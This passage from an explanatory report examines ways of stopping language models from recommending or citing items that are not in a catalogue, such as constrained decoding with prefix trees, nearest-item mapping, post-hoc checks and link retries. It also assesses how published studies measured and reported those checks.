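The simplest method is to list the permitted titles in the prompt. Models mostly copy correctly from a short list, as *Beyond Utility* showed with 20 candidates. But the prompt grows with the catalogue, as *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. At 20 tokens a title, listing the 890,874 toys in Ravikumar's audit would add about 18 million tokens to every request.

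A search can shorten the list to, say, 50 records that fit the request, and the model then chooses among them. In the agent-style recommenders that Wang and colleagues describe, the model can call the search tool itself and refine its choice. However, the search may miss the best items, and the model can still add a title from memory.

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing titles that are not in the catalogue. The system stores the catalogue's titles in a prefix tree, where titles that start the same way share a branch, and the model can only write a title by following a branch to its end.

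Item codes replace titles with short sequences of numbers. *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* describes a version in which a program computes an embedding of each item's text and finds the closest of 256 standard embeddings. The program records that embedding's number, subtracts the embedding, and repeats this on the remainder until it has four numbers. Similar items tend to share their first numbers, which helps the model apply what it has learned about one item to others. Four numbers allow about 4.3 billion codes, nearly all of which belong to no item, so the model still needs a prefix tree.

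BIGRec, which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems*, introduced, lets the model write freely and then finds the nearest real item. Their example of an invented title is "Iron Man (Sichuan dialect)", which might suit a viewer from Sichuan if it existed. BIGRec computes embeddings of the generated text and of every catalogue item, and ranks the items by distance:

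*D_i* = ‖*e_i* − *g*‖

where *e_i* is the embedding of item *i* and *g* is the embedding of the generated text. The system can also shrink the distances of popular items, so that a well-known film beats an obscure one that is slightly closer. That may improve a recommendation, but it would be a bad way to identify which film the model had named.

### A prefix tree with three titles

Suppose a catalogue contains only *Toy Story*, *Toy Story 2* and *Toy Soldiers*, and each word is one token. At each step, the system looks up which tokens can come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model's probabilities here are made up:

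| Text so far | Model's own probabilities | Tokens in the tree | Probabilities after restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "The" 60%, "Toy" 10%, others 30% | "Toy" | "Toy" 100% |
| "Toy" | "Story" 60%, "Soldiers" 20%, others 20% | "Story", "Soldiers" | "Story" 75%, "Soldiers" 25% |
| "Toy Story" | "3" 70%, "2" 15%, end 10%, others 5% | "2", end | "2" 60%, end 40% |
| "Toy Soldiers" | End 100% | End | End 100% |

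The model can't write *Toy Story 3*, because "3" isn't in the tree, but the restriction also distorts the choice among the remaining films. After "Toy", the model's own probabilities are 20% for *Toy Soldiers*, 9% for *Toy Story 2* (60% × 15%) and 6% for *Toy Story*. If the model picks one token at a time under the restriction, *Toy Soldiers* goes from the most likely of the three to the least likely, at 25%, against 45% for *Toy Story 2* and 30% for *Toy Story*. This happens because most of the probability of "Story" came from *Toy Story 3*, which isn't in the catalogue.

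Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* that this kind of error occurs even if the model's original probabilities are perfect. The model chooses early tokens without accounting for which continuations the catalogue contains.

A common remedy is beam search, which keeps several partial titles and compares their total probabilities. If it kept two partial titles, it would find *Toy Soldiers* in the example. In a large catalogue, it may drop a good title before completing it. Wu and colleagues simulated this on a collection of 8.8 million passages with 256 possible first tokens. When the search kept the 50 most probable first tokens, it retained only 54% to 68% of the first tokens that led to the most relevant passages. The most probable first token led to a relevant passage 70% to 91% of the time, so the problem is worse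 for a list of recommendations than for a single one.

MovieLens files *The Matrix* under "Matrix", so a model restricted to catalogue titles can't generate it after starting with "The". Lin and colleagues use an index that lets the model start from any point in a title. A simpler solution for this example is to store titles as people normally write them.

### What restriction did for accuracy

*Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* describes RecLM, which applies three methods to the same model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained the model to write one marker before each recommended item and another after it. Between the markers, RecLM either retrieves the nearest item, restricts the model to catalogue titles, or restricts it to item codes. The model writes normally outside the markers. For the method that uses catalogue titles, another model first shortens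 long product titles.

The tests used 10,000 people for each of three catalogues: 11,726 Steam games, 34,452 Amazon film and television products, and 49,985 Amazon toys. The researchers hid the last item in each person's history. The hit rate is the share of people whose hidden item appeared among ten recommendations.

| System | Out of catalogue: games | Films | Toys | Hit rate: games | Films | Toys |
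|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 61.2% | 89.6% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, told in the prompt to write markers | 2.6% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| BIGRec | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| RecLM, nearest item | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0% | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| RecLM, catalogue titles | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.7% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| RecLM, item codes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 17.0% | 7.1% |
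| SASRec, a conventional recommender | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 6.9% | 15.1% | 5.9% |

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its rates are mainly of historical interest. Its 61% rate for films is far above the 1% to 3% in Ravikumar's audit, probably in part because Amazon product titles are harder to reproduce than MovieLens film titles.

The second row shows what can go wrong when a model without the special training has to turn on the restriction by writing the marker. Any title it writes without a marker is unrestricted. In a separate test with a longer conversation, Llama without this training wrote exactly ten markers in only 40% to 72% of its replies, while the two restricted versions of RecLM always did.

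Training without restriction doesn't solve the problem. Boz, Zorgdrager and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sequential Recommendations with LLMs*, found that it cut hallucinated items by half at best. The RecLM researchers also tested a trained version of their model with and without the prefix tree, and before adding any other improvements:

| | Games | Films | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-catalogue rate without the tree | 1.8% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
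| Repeated items without the tree | 2.3% | 39.3% | 34.6% |
| Hit rate without the tree | 7.3% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Hit rate with the tree | 7.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

The tree reduced both kinds of wasted recommendation to zero. Accuracy rose by almost half for toys but only slightly for games and films. The effects of removing missing items and removing repeats can't be separated in this experiment, because the tree also counts how often the model has used each branch and blocks duplicates. Repeats barely lowered accuracy for films. Without the tree, the hit rate was 13.0% for the first five places and 13.3% for all ten, so the last five hardly ever contained the hidden film.

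### Real items can still be poor recommendations

The out-of-catalogue rate doesn't measure how good the recommendations are. A program that showed everyone the same ten bestsellers from the catalogue would have a rate of zero. In the film test, BIGRec also had a rate of zero, but its hit rate was 8.6%, compared with 14.7% for RecLM with catalogue titles. SASRec, which chooses among item numbers and writes no text, had a hit rate of 15.1%.

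The gap between BIGRec and RecLM may not be due to mapping alone. RecLM's training data included extra recommendations from SASRec. The researchers gave two rival systems the same help, but they don't mention doing so for BIGRec. The comparison with and without the prefix tree is better evidence of what restriction does, because only the decoding changed.

Low hit rates also don't mean all the other recommendations were bad. The test counts only one item per person as correct, and someone who bought one film might have been equally happy with another.

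Training a model to recommend items can damage its other abilities. After training on toys, the nearest-item version of RecLM solved 34% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 78% for the original model. The version restricted to catalogue titles still solved 77%. A shop assistant needs some arithmetic, for example to add up prices.

### When is restriction practical?

Constrained decoding can work with a large catalogue. In the RecLM study, building a prefix tree for a million items took 30 seconds, and using a tree slowed the model's writing by only 5% to 8%.

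YouTube uses the method on a much larger scale. In *Vectorizing the Trie*, Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026) restricted a recommender to about 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days. An ordinary prefix tree on a separate processor would have more than tripled the time needed to generate recommendations. Their version stores the tree as a table on the same chip as the model and adds 0.25% to that time.

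Every video that the restricted model recommended met the seven-day limit. When YouTube added the model to its other sources of recommendations for short videos, views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1% and the click-through rate by 0.15%. The test didn't include the same model with a filter, so it doesn't show that restriction worked better than filtering. But Su and colleagues argue that a filter could leave no videos to recommend, since an unrestricted model might use all its computing time on old ones.

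The YouTube system also shows that a catalogue can change often, as long as someone keeps rebuilding the tree. The model can generate a new item as soon as it is in the tree, but may rarely do so without having trained on it. In a test with new users and items, RecLM's hit rate for films was 4.2%, compared with 14.7% in the main test. Items can also sell out between rebuilds, so a shop should still check availability before showing them.

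Users of commercial models usually can't add a prefix tree, but they can restrict the model to a short list. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes a feature that makes a response follow a specified format, including a fixed list of allowed values. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar feature based on constrained decoding. An undated user post, *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*, quotes an OpenAI error message that rejects a list of 520 values because the limit is 500, though that limit may have changed since.

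A shop with a larger catalogue can search it first and pass the best few hundred items to the model as allowed values. If that is impractical, it can mention the catalogue in the prompt. This lowered the out-of-catalogue rate for both models Ravikumar tested on Yelp, but not to zero.

Restricting the model is a poor choice for scholarly references because no database lists every paper. A model restricted to one database couldn't cite a paper outside it, and might cite a less relevant one instead. Unless "none" was an option, it would also produce a citation even when no paper supported the claim. The reader would then get a real paper that doesn't support the text, which is harder to notice than an invented one.

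### The text around the title

RecLM lifts the restriction as soon as the title ends, so any facts that follow still need a check against the item's record.

The tree can also cause errors if the model gives its reason before the title, because it may force the model to name a different film from the one it has just described. A request for something like *Toy Story 3* might produce a paragraph about that film, followed by the title *Toy Story 2*. Putting the title first avoids this, because the model then writes the description after it has produced a real title.

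### What to do with an item that fails

A system that checks afterwards has to decide what to do with each item that fails. The right choice depends on how much the user needs that particular item:

| Action | Where it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | Lists with plenty of other suggestions | The list may be too short |
| Replace it with a similar item | Shops, where a substitute may do | The description may no longer fit |
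| Report the error and ask the model again | References and links | It takes longer, and the model may repeat the error |
| Give no recommendation | Requests that no item meets | A false rejection leaves the user with nothing |
| Send it to a person | Suspected fabrication, risky software | It is slow and expensive |

Dropping items means that the model has to generate more of them. If a share *r* of candidates fails the check, filling ten places takes an average of

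10 / (1 − *r*)

candidates. At the hand-labelled rates in Ravikumar's audit, that is just over 10 for films and about 20 for toys. With a failure rate of 50%, generating exactly 20 candidates would often not be enough. If failures are independent, 20 candidates contain at least ten that pass only 59% of the time. To fill the list 95% of the time, the shop would need 28.

A strict matcher increases the waste, because *r* includes real catalogue items that the check wrongly rejects. Token-sort matching rejected 90% of the toys in Ravikumar's sample, so filling ten places would take about 100 candidates. Improving the matcher could save more computing time than improving the model.

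Replacing an item can turn a correct description into a false one. Suppose the bookshop's model recommends *Dandelion Wine* and adds that it follows a twelve-year-old boy through the summer of 1928. The shop doesn't stock the book, so the system substitutes *Fahrenheit 451*, another novel by Ray Bradbury. If the system changes only the title, *Fahrenheit 451* appears with a description of a boy's summer in 1928. A catalogue check of the title and author would miss the error. The system should discard the old description and write a new one from the new book's record.

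Dropping an item can leave similar traces. For example, "the other two are funnier" no longer makes sense if one of the three films has been dropped. It is safer to settle the list before the model writes about it.

### A check in Alipay's search

Alipay, the Chinese payment app, combines replacement with a second check when users search for investment funds and insurance. *Alleviating LLM-based Generative Retrieval Hallucination in Alipay Search* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to answer a query with product titles. For each generated title, a word search finds five similar products in the catalogue. A second language model compares these with the query by company, product type and duration, and the system keeps only those that pass every comparison.

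In this study, "hallucination" mostly means a product that doesn't suit the query. For example, when someone searched for one-day accident insurance, the basic model's results included a one-year air accident policy, which the full system left out.

The table gives the share of results that human reviewers judged relevant. The full system also includes extra training on explanations of why products were or weren't relevant.

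| System | Funds | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Word search alone | 69.3% | 47.3% |
| Basic model | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Extra training, no check | 85.5% | 86.2% |
| Extra training and check | 87.2% | 90.1% |

The check improved the results by about 2 percentage points for funds and 4 for insurance, where queries tend to be vaguer.

Alipay then added the full system to its existing search. The number of purchases rose by 1.3% for funds and 1.9% for insurance. These increases show the value of the whole system, because users in the comparison group got no results from the new model. Shen and colleagues don't report how many generated titles were missing from the catalogue.

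### Returning broken links to the model

Asking a model to correct its own mistakes works well for web links, where a program can test whether a page opens. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems with web search and found that 5% to 18% of the links the systems cited didn't work. Between 3% and 13% of all links didn't work and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so those pages had probably never existed. For the two research agents, which run many searches to write a long report, this second rate was 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's.

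Rao and colleagues then gave three models a program that tests links. The models answered 435 questions, received the test results and could replace any links that failed. The last column gives the share of links that the program couldn't classify.

| Model | Broken links before | Broken links after | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
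| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are less certain than they look. The paper's breakdown of the links implies that 2.4% were broken for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. The breakdown may include links that the models later replaced, though this wouldn't explain why Claude's figure is lower.

Many websites block automated visitors, so the researchers opened 600 of the unknown links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If that share applies to all three models, it adds 1 to 2 percentage points to each final rate. The program also didn't test whether the pages behind working links support the claims.

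The models may have improved partly by citing fewer links. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question with the program, compared with 46 without it in the researchers' larger test. Most readers would probably find 11 working links more useful than 46 that include several broken ones.

Retrying is less effective with a weaker model. In an early trial with GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of the final links were still broken. The model ran the program but kept generating links that had already failed, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. A system that retries should therefore keep its own list of rejected links and delete any that the model repeats.

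## How do applied studies report their checks?

Many applied studies use a catalogue check for some other purpose, such as comparing recommenders or helping librarians. They usually describe what they compared the output with, but they give less evidence that the comparison was accurate. None of the seven studies in the table below measured whether users received fewer errors.

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues asked six language models to name leading physicists (*Whose Name Comes Up?*, 2025). Zhu, Steck and colleagues trained models to recommend films from a catalogue (*Rank-GRPO*, 2025). Naser checked 69,557 references from ten models (*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 2026). Tang and Jiang built tools that check generated subject headings for library books (*Better Recommendations*, 2025).

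| Study | Compared with | What counted as a match | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eberhard and colleagues | Films that Reddit users suggested, 2016–17 | Same year and same title, in any language on IMDb | Counted as misses |
| Barolo and colleagues | American Physical Society (APS) records since 1893 | A publication in an APS journal | Counted as not a real scientist |
| Zhu and colleagues | Catalogue films that the user liked | One of those films, not already listed | Earned no reward in training |
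| Naser | Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar | A score of at least 80 out of 100 for title, authors and year | Counted as hallucinated |
| Tang and Jiang | Live Library of Congress service | The service lists the heading (similarity threshold not stated) | Returned to the model |
| Shen and colleagues | Alipay's funds and insurance (date not stated) | A model finds the company, type and duration suitable | Dropped |
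| Denny and colleagues | ACM Digital Library, 1 April 2026 | Same DOI or a similar title | Some searched for again, then by hand |

### What a failed match means

In the film study, Eberhard and colleagues compared each list the model produced with the films that Reddit users had suggested in reply to the same request. An excellent thriller that no user had suggested counted as a miss, just as an invented title would, so a failed match doesn't mean that the model invented a film.

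The 296 requests averaged about 31 suggestions each. A list of ten films can't cover them all, so even perfect lists would average an F1 of only 0.57. The best model, GPT-4o, scored about 0.21, which was 70% better than the best older method. These scores are useful for comparing recommenders, but they can't be converted into hallucination rates.

Exact and looser matching gave similar results, which suggests that small differences in spelling didn't affect the comparison much. But both rules could reject the same correct film, for example if the model used a nickname that IMDb doesn't list, so the similar results don't show that either rule matches a person's judgment.

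Barolo and colleagues asked the models for physicists who had published in APS journals. A name without an APS publication was a wrong answer, but could still belong to a real physicist who had published elsewhere. By this test, the models mostly named real scientists. Computer Weekly reports that the models sometimes invented names, particularly when asked for long lists.

People's names are also harder to match than most titles. An invented physicist with a common name may match a real one, and a real physicist may publish under several versions of a name. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), a larger follow-up with 22 models, used OpenAlex to link these versions.

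The follow-up also shows that an error rate can depend on which responses are counted. Espín-Noboa and Méndez sorted responses into seven groups and analysed only two, those with a usable list of names and those with a usable list plus extra text. They left out responses that mixed names with placeholders. If those responses also contained more invented people, excluding them made the models look more accurate. The results also describe each model near its best, because the researchers had set its temperature, which controls how random its output is, to the value that gave the most accurate answers while keeping most responses usable.

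Bogers, Gäde and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Known-Item Retrieval Capabilities of LLMs*, had a clearer way to recognise wrong answers because they used only forum posts in which someone described a half-remembered book, game or film and confirmed the answer. Four models tried to name each item several times. The models weren't particularly good at it, and the results differed greatly between models and between books, games and films.

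When the correct answer is confirmed, researchers need a catalogue only to separate invented items from real but wrong ones. The project's code, biirrr's *LLM Complex Leisure Search*, can look up games in IGDB, a video game database, using a default or an exact search. An invented title might match a similar game in the default search and nothing in the exact one. To interpret a fabrication rate, a reader needs to know which search the researchers used and whether a person reviewed the results.

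Denny and colleagues checked 113,588 references from computing education papers against the ACM Digital Library, and 73,968 (65%) matched nothing. This is unsurprising, because the library mainly covers the ACM's own publications. Denny and colleagues didn't treat these failures as hallucinations. They narrowed the unmatched references to 904 that seemed to cite a computing education venue, then looked those up in Semantic Scholar. That left 239 to search for by hand.

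They also found mistakes among the references that did match. The program flagged 1,278 of these because the authors seemed to differ from those in the matched record. In 450 cases, it had linked the reference to the wrong record, such as a paper with a title similar to that of the cited blog post. In another 229, the published reference was correct but the ACM's data had garbled it.

### The 29,028 references that Naser called hallucinated

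Naser's program gives each reference a score from 0 to 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each of the three measures runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in both titles combined. A score of at least 80 is a "confirmed" match, and 65 to 79 is "probable". The main results count only confirmed matches as real, so the other 29,028 references (41.7%), including the probable matches, count as hallucinated.

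Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each group:

| Score | References | Real, according to the web search |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 40,529 | 75 of 75 |
| 65 to 79 | 16,939 | 71 of 75 |
| Below 65 | 12,089 | 8 of 75 |

Applying these shares to the full groups suggests that about 17,300 of the 29,028 "hallucinated" references were real works, leaving about 11,700 fabricated, or 17% of all the references. Naser describes the published rates as conservative, but wrongly rejecting real works makes them too high. The estimate of 17,300 is uncertain because the samples were small and a language model judged them. Some of the real works may also have been cited with wrong details, which would make those references faulty but not fabricated.

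The formula can reject a correct reference because of a missing subtitle. The full title of Naser's own paper has more than 20 different words, and the part before the colon has seven. If a model's reference gave only that part, with the right author and year, it would score about 59 against a record with the full title, which is below both thresholds. A reference with a real title and the right year but entirely invented authors scores 80 and passes.

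The threshold also affects the comparison between models. The table gives the hallucination rates for six of the ten:

| Model | Only scores of 80 or more count as real | Scores of 65 or more count as real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

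With the lower threshold, the worst model's rate is about 2.6 times the best model's, instead of five times. GPT-5-nano falls from second place to fifth and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fourth to second, so the choice between these two models depends on the threshold.

The same verdicts affect the evidence for Naser's suggestion to trust references that several models produce independently. In the paper, 95.6% of titles named by at least three models had a match, compared with 16.5% of titles named by only one. But a real title with a few wrong words will often come from only one model and will also tend to fail the match, so some of the difference may come from wording errors rather than invented titles.

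Naser also trained a program to recognise hallucinated references from their text alone. It learned from the same labels, and most of the references labelled hallucinated were probably real, so it may have learned partly to spot incomplete references. For example, 22% of the confirmed references contained "et al.", compared with 5% of the others.

### Using the catalogue to train the model

Zhu and colleagues use the catalogue during training, so that the model learns to name films in it. A stronger model, such as GPT-4o, suggests films for a set of conversations. A program scores each suggestion by its place in the list and transfers the scores to catalogue films. A suggestion outside the catalogue can only add to the scores of similar films inside it. After further adjustments, the highest-scoring films form the example lists used to train the smaller model.

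The smaller model then generates its own lists and earns rewards for good ones. A standard way to score a list is

DCG = Σ rel_*k* / log₂(*k* + 1)

where *k* is a film's place in the list. The relevance, rel_*k*, is 1 if the user liked the film and it hasn't already appeared in the list, and 0 otherwise. A suitable film in third place therefore adds 1/log₂(4), or 0.5. An invented title adds nothing, but neither does a repeat or a real film that the user didn't mention.

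This treatment makes sense for a film service, since none of the three is a useful recommendation. However, it doesn't penalize inventions more than the other two, and a low score doesn't show how often the model generated titles that aren't in the catalogue.

The usual training method also gives every word in a list the same credit, based on the whole list's score, so an invented title in tenth place can be rewarded for the nine good films above it. Rank-GRPO instead scores each place using only the film there and those that follow.

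Matching errors here affect what the model learns, unlike in an ordinary check. If the program doesn't recognise a correct title, the model gets no reward for it and becomes less likely to write it that way again. This could teach the model to use the catalogue's wording, but could also steer it away from a good film.

### Why a valid subject heading can be wrong for the book

Tang and Jiang's check of subject headings has three stages:

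1. The model receives information about a book, such as its title, abstract and table of contents, and suggests headings.
2. A program looks up each suggestion in the Library of Congress service and returns the results to the model, including official wordings and related terms.
3. The model revises its suggestions and gives the librarian a final list, often with links to the official entries.

They built this process into a custom version of ChatGPT, a browser extension and a server that other language models can use. They report no accuracy figure for any stage, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT suggested headings for 30 theses without this check. Only about half of the headings were both valid and specific enough. A similar test of the new tools would show how much the lookup helps.

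The model writes the final list after the lookup, with no second lookup, so it could still change a valid heading into an invalid one, although a librarian who follows the links should notice.

A lookup can show that a heading is official, but not that it suits the book. Suppose a history of the tea trade has one short chapter on porcelain. "Porcelain" would pass the lookup, but cataloguers follow a "20% rule", under which a heading's topic should make up at least a fifth of the book. "Tea" would also pass, although it is too broad. The lookup service has no information about the book, so someone has to compare the heading with the book's contents.

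The lookup may also reject a correct heading, because cataloguers can add places, periods and other subdivisions under detailed rules, and a correct combination may have no entry of its own. Tang and Jiang mention a proposal to store terms that aren't official headings as ordinary keywords, which would help readers find the book without adding false headings to the record.

### Was the check accurate, and did users benefit?

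Researchers can show that they ran a check by describing their method. Showing that the check was accurate requires comparing its verdicts with more reliable ones, and showing that it helped users requires comparing people who received checked output with people who didn't. The table also includes Ravikumar's audit for comparison, because it tested the matcher on 201 titles labelled by hand.

| Study | Share that failed | Evidence of accuracy | Evidence about users |
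|---|---|---|---|
| Ravikumar | 0.6% to 61% | Hand labels for accepted and rejected titles | None |
| Eberhard and colleagues | Implied by the precision score | Two matching rules gave similar results | None |
| Naser | 41.7% | A language model reviewed 225 verdicts | None |
| Denny and colleagues | 65%, before further searches | People reviewed flagged references | None |
| Tang and Jiang | Not stated | Not stated | Favourable comments |
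| Shen and colleagues | Not stated | People judged results with and without the check | Clicks and purchases |

Denny and colleagues' review is good evidence about the references they flagged, but it can't show how many hallucinations went unflagged. Alipay's reviewers found that the check made the results more relevant, but their judgements don't show how often it rejected suitable products.

*RAG-VisualRec* (2025) added generated plot summaries to MovieLens. It used other models, rather than a catalogue, to score the summaries for contradictions, departures from the known facts and offensive content. The paper rightly states that these scores don't replace human verification.

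Of these studies, Alipay's live trial comes closest to measuring a benefit to users. When users searched for funds without entering a particular name or code, clicks rose by 12.7% and purchases by 11.8%. But these gains came from the whole system, and a purchase doesn't show that the product was suitable. Someone might buy the wrong insurance policy and not find out until they make a claim.

Tang and Jiang describe cataloguers' comments as enthusiastic. The cataloguers said the tools saved time and reduced repetitive work, which may well be true. Their comments are weaker evidence of accuracy, because people can't report errors they haven't noticed.

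People may also prefer a system that gives them less help in finding errors. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 550 people read a language model's answers. Some also saw a fixed set of web search results, some had live search results, and the rest had none. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, yet people rated the system most favourably when it showed no results. This suggests that satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, though the experiment didn't involve a catalogue check.

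A better trial would randomly give some users checked output and others unchecked output. Reviewers who didn't know which was which could then count the errors in both and the correct items that the check had removed.

### What a report should state

A rejection rate is hard to interpret unless the report gives the following information:

- The catalogue, its date and how the researchers chose its contents. Shen and colleagues give no date. Narasimhan and Narasimhan are more informative. They state that their films came from The Movie Database and that they favoured popular ones, so a reader can tell that the results may not apply to obscure films.
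- What a missing record means. In Barolo and colleagues' study, a real physicist who never published in an APS journal would count as not real.
- The fields, the matching rule and the threshold. Lowering Naser's threshold from 80 to 65 cuts the hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%.
- How often people agreed with the check, for both accepted and rejected items. Denny and colleagues reviewed only flagged references, and Naser relied on another model.
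- How many outputs the researchers left out, and why. Items that the program couldn't read or look up need their own count, because they are neither matches nor inventions. Confusing them with inventions contributed to the 17% rate that İlter later withdrew.
- What happened to rejected items, and whether anything checked the replacements. Tang and Jiang's model can change its headings after the only lookup.
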